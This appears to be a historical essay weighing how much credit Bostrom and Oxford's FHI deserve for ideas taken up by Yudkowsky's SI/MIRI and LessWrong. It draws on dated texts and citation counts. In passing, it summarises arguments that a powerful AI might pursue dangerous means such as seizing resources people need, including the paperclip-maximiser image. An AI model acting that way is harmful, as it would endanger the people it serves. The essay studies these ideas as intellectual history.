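FHI has a stronger claim to have developed the ideas than to have invented them. Bostrom wrote his note defining a singleton and revised his definition of existential risk while he directed the institute. His colleagues applied the concept of information hazards to biology and worked out how differential technological development might guide governments. Sandberg says the institute usually found a neglected topic, showed that researchers could make progress on it, attracted talented people and then moved on. An institute that works this way may lose credit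 when it succeeds, because newcomers learn the subject from whoever took it over.

Bostrom's claim about the rationalist community is fair if "helped incubate" means a modest contribution. Ough bases a similar claim on FHI staff having co-founded Overcoming Bias, though they wrote little of it.

### A common milieu

Muehlhauser's history also contains much of the case for a shared origin. He thought Vernor Vinge had probably done more than anyone else to start discussion of AI risk, particularly on the Extropians list and SL4. Members of these lists discussed Friendly AI long before academic publications made it better known. They also discussed "oracle" AI, which would only answer questions.

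From the Oxford side, Sandberg writes that FHI "formalized many discussions" already under way in the early AI safety community, and gives the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses as examples. The orthogonality thesis holds that a highly intelligent machine need not have good goals. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that machines with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same dangerous means, such as acquiring resources. Bostrom, FHI's director, published both under these names in 2012. By then Yudkowsky and his co-authors at SI had argued that an AI might take the resources people need to survive, and had cited the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro. But Bostrom had put much the same point as the orthogonality thesis to Yudkowsky in 1998, so the discussions that FHI formalised included some of Bostrom's own.

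The two groups also read many of the same authors. Bostrom's 2009 essay and SI's 2010 paper both cite Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Hanson, Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. When Yudkowsky released his first full draft on Friendly AI in April 2001, he told the Extropians that SI was circulating it "in the community first", before an official launch.

This account helps explain why Bostrom and Yudkowsky had similar concerns about nanotechnology, superintelligence and a world under one authority. It explains less about particular definitions. For example, Yudkowsky named Bostrom as the source of "existential" risks on the same mailing list whose ideas this account treats as shared. The account also does not fit anthropic reasoning well, because Bostrom took that subject largely from academic physics and philosophy.

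### An exchange in both directions

According to Muehlhauser, SI collaborated regularly with researchers at FHI by 2012. He expected Bostrom's next book, which became *Superintelligence*, to organise much of the published and unpublished work that people at the two institutes had done over the previous decade. If it did, an influential Oxford book drew heavily on SI's work, including some that nobody could cite because SI had not released it.

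Some of the joint work is easy to identify. Bostrom and Yudkowsky asked in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* how to keep AI safe as it approaches human intelligence and when a machine would itself deserve moral consideration, and each signed the paper under his own institute's name. Sandberg's report lists research on "corrigible" AI, which would allow people to correct it, among FHI's achievements. The paper he cites has four authors, including Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Soares and Yudkowsky of MIRI. Anyone organising a history by institution has to credit such a paper to one institute or count it twice.

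Each side was already borrowing from the other in 2001, but the influence could have been roughly equal or could have come almost entirely from one side. A more precise estimate requires looking at each idea separately.

### The origins of the seven ideas

The table gives the earliest known text in which Bostrom set out each idea, and where he was working at the time. The fourth column gives a clear early use by Yudkowsky, at SI or on LessWrong, though not necessarily the first. The last column gives the strongest influence for which there is direct evidence, whether that was adopting a word, relying on an argument or making a decision.

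| Idea | Bostrom's text | Bostrom's affiliation | Clear early use | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singleton | Message to the Extropians, September 1998 | London School of Economics | Yudkowsky, December 1998 | Argument, without the word |
| Existential risk | Talk and paper, spring 2001 | Yale | Yudkowsky, 30 April 2001 | Word |
| Anthropic reasoning | *Anthropic Bias*, 2002, from his doctoral thesis | London, then Yale | Dai and Yudkowsky on LessWrong, 2009 | Argument |
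| Differential technological development | *Existential Risks*, 2002 | Yale | Muehlhauser, about January 2012 | Part of MIRI's case for secrecy, 2018 |
| Astronomical waste | *Astronomical Waste*, 2003 | Oxford, before FHI | Comments on Yudkowsky's 2008 post | Argument |
| Information hazard | Draft of December 2009 | FHI | Yudkowsky, some time after the 2010 ban | Word |
| Unilateralist's curse | Working paper, 2013, with Sandberg and Douglas | FHI | Petrov Day, 2019 | Decision to hold the exercise |

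Bostrom set out four of the ideas while he was in London or at Yale, and published a fifth at Oxford before he had an institute of his own. Only information hazards and the unilateralist's curse clearly first appeared after FHI opened. Ough lists both among the ideas for which FHI's staff were at least partly responsible, drawing on a retrospective by the former FHI scholar Fin Moorhouse.

These affiliations are easy to get wrong. When the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* printed *Existential Risks* in 2002, Bostrom gave his address as the philosophy department at Yale. The copy on his own website now has "Oxford University" under his name and notes that the first version dates from 2001. Academics often update their details, and Bostrom spent more than twenty years at Oxford, but someone who reads only this copy will naturally conclude that the paper came from there.

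Journalists and historians have dated Bostrom's move to Oxford both too early and too late. Ough, discussing Bostrom's work of 2001, says that he had reached Oxford "by this point", but Bostrom had not yet moved there when he wrote the paper on existential risk. Muehlhauser wrote that Bostrom was still at Yale when he became an adviser to SI, but Bostrom took that role in 2004 or later and had moved to Oxford by 2003.

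Oxford gets more credit if the ideas in the table are dated by when they reached SI and LessWrong. Yudkowsky took up only the singleton and existential risk before FHI existed. The other five entered the discussion while Bostrom was directing the institute, although he had published three of them earlier. For example, Muehlhauser wrote about differential technological development in 2012. The term came from a paper Bostrom wrote at Yale ten years earlier, but by 2012 he was running an Oxford institute that collaborated with SI. FHI may therefore have done more to spread the ideas than to originate them, although the dates alone cannot show that people adopted them because of FHI.

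### Counting references

Another way to measure Bostrom's influence on SI is to count how often SI cited him. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the 2010 paper by Yudkowsky and his co-authors, is suitable for this because it is short and introduces SI's whole case to newcomers. The count below includes every work in the reference list that Bostrom wrote, co-wrote or edited, plus each citation of those works in the text, including the recommended reading.

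| What the count covers | Total |
|---|---|
| Works by or edited by Bostrom in the reference list | 5 of 26 |
| Citations of those works in the text | 6 |
| Recommended readings by Bostrom | 3 of 6 |
| Mentions of FHI by name | 1 |

The text cites Bostrom more often than anyone else. Omohundro has five citations and Yudkowsky has four. A reader who followed SI's suggestions for further reading would have spent half the time on Bostrom.

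The three recommended readings date from 2002 to 2004, before FHI was founded. They cover the possible causes of human extinction, the ethics of creating superintelligence, and the danger that evolution will favour software minds aimed only at reproduction. FHI appears only in the reference for Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 report on copying human brains onto computers.

The paper hardly uses Bostrom's vocabulary. The phrase "existential risk" appears only in the title of his 2002 article, and the paper uses "catastrophic risks" and "human extinction" instead. The other six terms do not appear. But the paper does rely on one of his arguments. To support the claim that some AIs would put reproduction ahead of human welfare, it cites "The Future of Human Evolution", Bostrom's 2004 article on the danger that competition will erode what people value. Bostrom used this danger as a reason for wanting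 a singleton. The SI paper adopts the argument about evolution but never mentions the singleton, so a search for Bostrom's terms would have missed the connection.

SI's other publications handled references very differently. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) cites and quotes Bostrom. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) defines the central terms of his plan for the first superintelligence without citing Bostrom or anyone else. Neither text could originally have cited FHI, which opened in 2005.

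By 2012 SI's researchers were writing more like academics. Muehlhauser and Helm began a chapter that year by claiming that a powerful AI with different goals from ours could be disastrous, and cited nine works in support. Bostrom wrote one of the nine, Yudkowsky wrote another, and they wrote a third together.

The same method can measure influence in the opposite direction. Bostrom's 2009 essay lists 35 works, of which he wrote or co-wrote nine, Hanson wrote four and Yudkowsky wrote one. Yudkowsky's share of that list is therefore 3 per cent, compared with Bostrom's 19 per cent of SI's list. But Bostrom's essay covers population, economic growth, ageing and space travel as well as AI, so he had fewer occasions to cite SI. Yudkowsky's chapter was also the only source Bostrom cited for the danger from superintelligent machines.

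### Why a count can be too low or too high

Yudkowsky cited very few people, so the absence of Bostrom from one of his texts is weak evidence that Bostrom didn't influence it. Muehlhauser complained that *Creating Friendly AI* cited hardly any of the relevant work in AI, philosophy or psychology, and invented new terms where others already existed. He thought this was still largely true of what Yudkowsky wrote alone. The 2010 paper refers to Bostrom many times, perhaps partly because it had several authors, including Shulman, who worked closely with Bostrom.

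A count of references also misses ideas that people pick up in conversation or treat as common property. Ough credits Bostrom with the paperclip maximiser, a machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips, and dates it to 2003. In 2004 Yudkowsky wrote that nobody would want an AI that "tiled the solar system with paperclips", and gave no source. He may have taken the image from Bostrom, Bostrom may have taken it from him, or both may have found it in the same discussions.

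The total for FHI is especially sensitive to the counting rules. The institute's name appears once in the 2010 paper, but two of the five works by Bostrom, the brain report and *Global Catastrophic Risks*, date from his time there. If one adds the two chapters Yudkowsky wrote for that book, FHI had some part in four of the 26 works, though the lower total is also defensible.

A high citation count can also overstate influence. SI had few academic publications and a poor reputation among academics, so it had reason to cite an Oxford philosopher even for points its staff had reached independently. Some citations also have little to do with SI's central argument. The 2010 paper cites the report on brain copying only to say that neuroscientists could investigate the subject, and it lists the whole of *Global Catastrophic Risks* mainly because Yudkowsky's chapters appear in it.

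Some references to Bostrom are to ideas that came partly from SI. The 2010 paper recommends *Existential Risks* as an overview of the causes of extinction, "including AI". SI was sending newcomers to Bostrom for an argument he had partly learned from SI, but in a count of references this appears only as Oxford's influence.

Counting citations in academic journals would probably favour FHI even more. FHI published heavily in journals from the start. In March 2012 Muehlhauser said that SI had more peer-reviewed publications forthcoming that year than it had published from 2001 to 2011. So for most of its first decade, SI's ideas appeared on mailing lists, blogs and its own website. A scholar who came across an idea there and wanted a respectable source to cite would often have found a paper by Bostrom.

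### Undercounted by whom

Journalists who covered FHI's closure did not undercount the Oxford influence. 404 Media says in its headline that the institute "pioneered" research on AI and existential risk, and in its summary that FHI and Bostrom "taught the world to fear" that risk. It also describes FHI as an organisation focused on the dangers of AI, which ignores the institute's early years.

If anything, this coverage gives SI too little credit. Ough writes that an FHI workshop brought together "hitherto disparate thinkers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky", who later became a prominent theorist of superintelligence. By then, Yudkowsky and Bostrom had been arguing for about ten years, and SI had existed for most of that time. A reader who knew only this account might think FHI had discovered Yudkowsky.

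The evidence of undercounting is better on SI's side. Muehlhauser's history concentrates on Yudkowsky, Hanson and Bostrom, and he apologised in it for giving Yudkowsky the most space, because the two worked together. The passage on Bostrom covers his degrees, his part in founding the World Transhumanist Association, his awards and his more than 470 interviews. It also quotes at length from his 1997 paper on what philosophers could say about the future, which gives anthropic reasoning as one example. But the passage does not mention that Bostrom defined existential risk, described a singleton or wrote about astronomical waste.

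Muehlhauser did mention differential technological development, but in his section on Yudkowsky, as the name that Bostrom "would later" give to Yudkowsky's selective support. This gets the dates right but ignores the differences between the two ideas. He also listed AI "as an existential risk" among the problems that Yudkowsky had tackled in 2001, without saying whose concept it was. A reader of this history would learn that Bostrom was important, but not that SI had taken some of its basic vocabulary from him.

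One LessWrong reader commented, half jokingly, that the summary had reduced his hero worship of Yudkowsky by 20 to 40 per cent. The remark suggests that at least some readers had given Yudkowsky even more credit than Muehlhauser did. SI's leaders did acknowledge their debt to Bostrom, though more clearly in their references than in their accounts of themselves. Brian Atkins was recommending Bostrom's work in 2002, and SI did so again in its 2010 paper.

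### Credit to Oxford or to Bostrom

Most of this omitted credit belongs to Bostrom personally, because five of the seven ideas are older than FHI. Saying that SI failed to credit Oxford therefore repeats the mistake in Sandberg's report, which treats Bostrom's earlier work as FHI's.

Crediting Bostrom alone for later work can be equally misleading. He had co-authors for the unilateralist's curse and the anthropic shadow, and anthropic decision theory was Armstrong's work. FHI paid several of these people and gave them offices, seminars and time to think about subjects that most philosophy departments would not have supported. If "Oxford" means this group, it deserves credit for much of how the ideas developed after 2005.

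The university itself has a weaker claim. It housed FHI, and its name gave FHI's work an authority that SI could not match, but it eventually closed FHI.

### Vocabulary or conduct

The case for undercounting is strongest for vocabulary. SI and LessWrong used "existential risk", "singleton" and "differential technological development" in Bostrom's sense, and dated texts show he used all three first. A history that omits his role in originating these terms is incomplete, even if its author thinks SI would have reached the same conclusions without them.

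It is much harder to show that historians have missed an influence on what SI did. The table's last column lists two decisions. Petrov Day is a voluntary exercise on a website, and Bostrom's principle was only part of MIRI's explanation for keeping research private. Yudkowsky credited the most important change, the turn from speed to safety, to his own insight into optimisation.

Yudkowsky's account could still be incomplete. People often forget who first gave them an argument, especially if they rejected it at the time, and he had known Bostrom's case for caution for four years before he changed course. Bostrom may also have influenced SI in private. Tyler Emerson, who became SI's executive director in 2004, recruited Bostrom as an adviser. That is weak evidence of influence because SI seldom consulted its advisers, but Bostrom may have been an exception, since he knew Yudkowsky better than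 most of them did. Published references cannot settle this, but letters between the two men or SI's internal records from 2002 to 2005 could.
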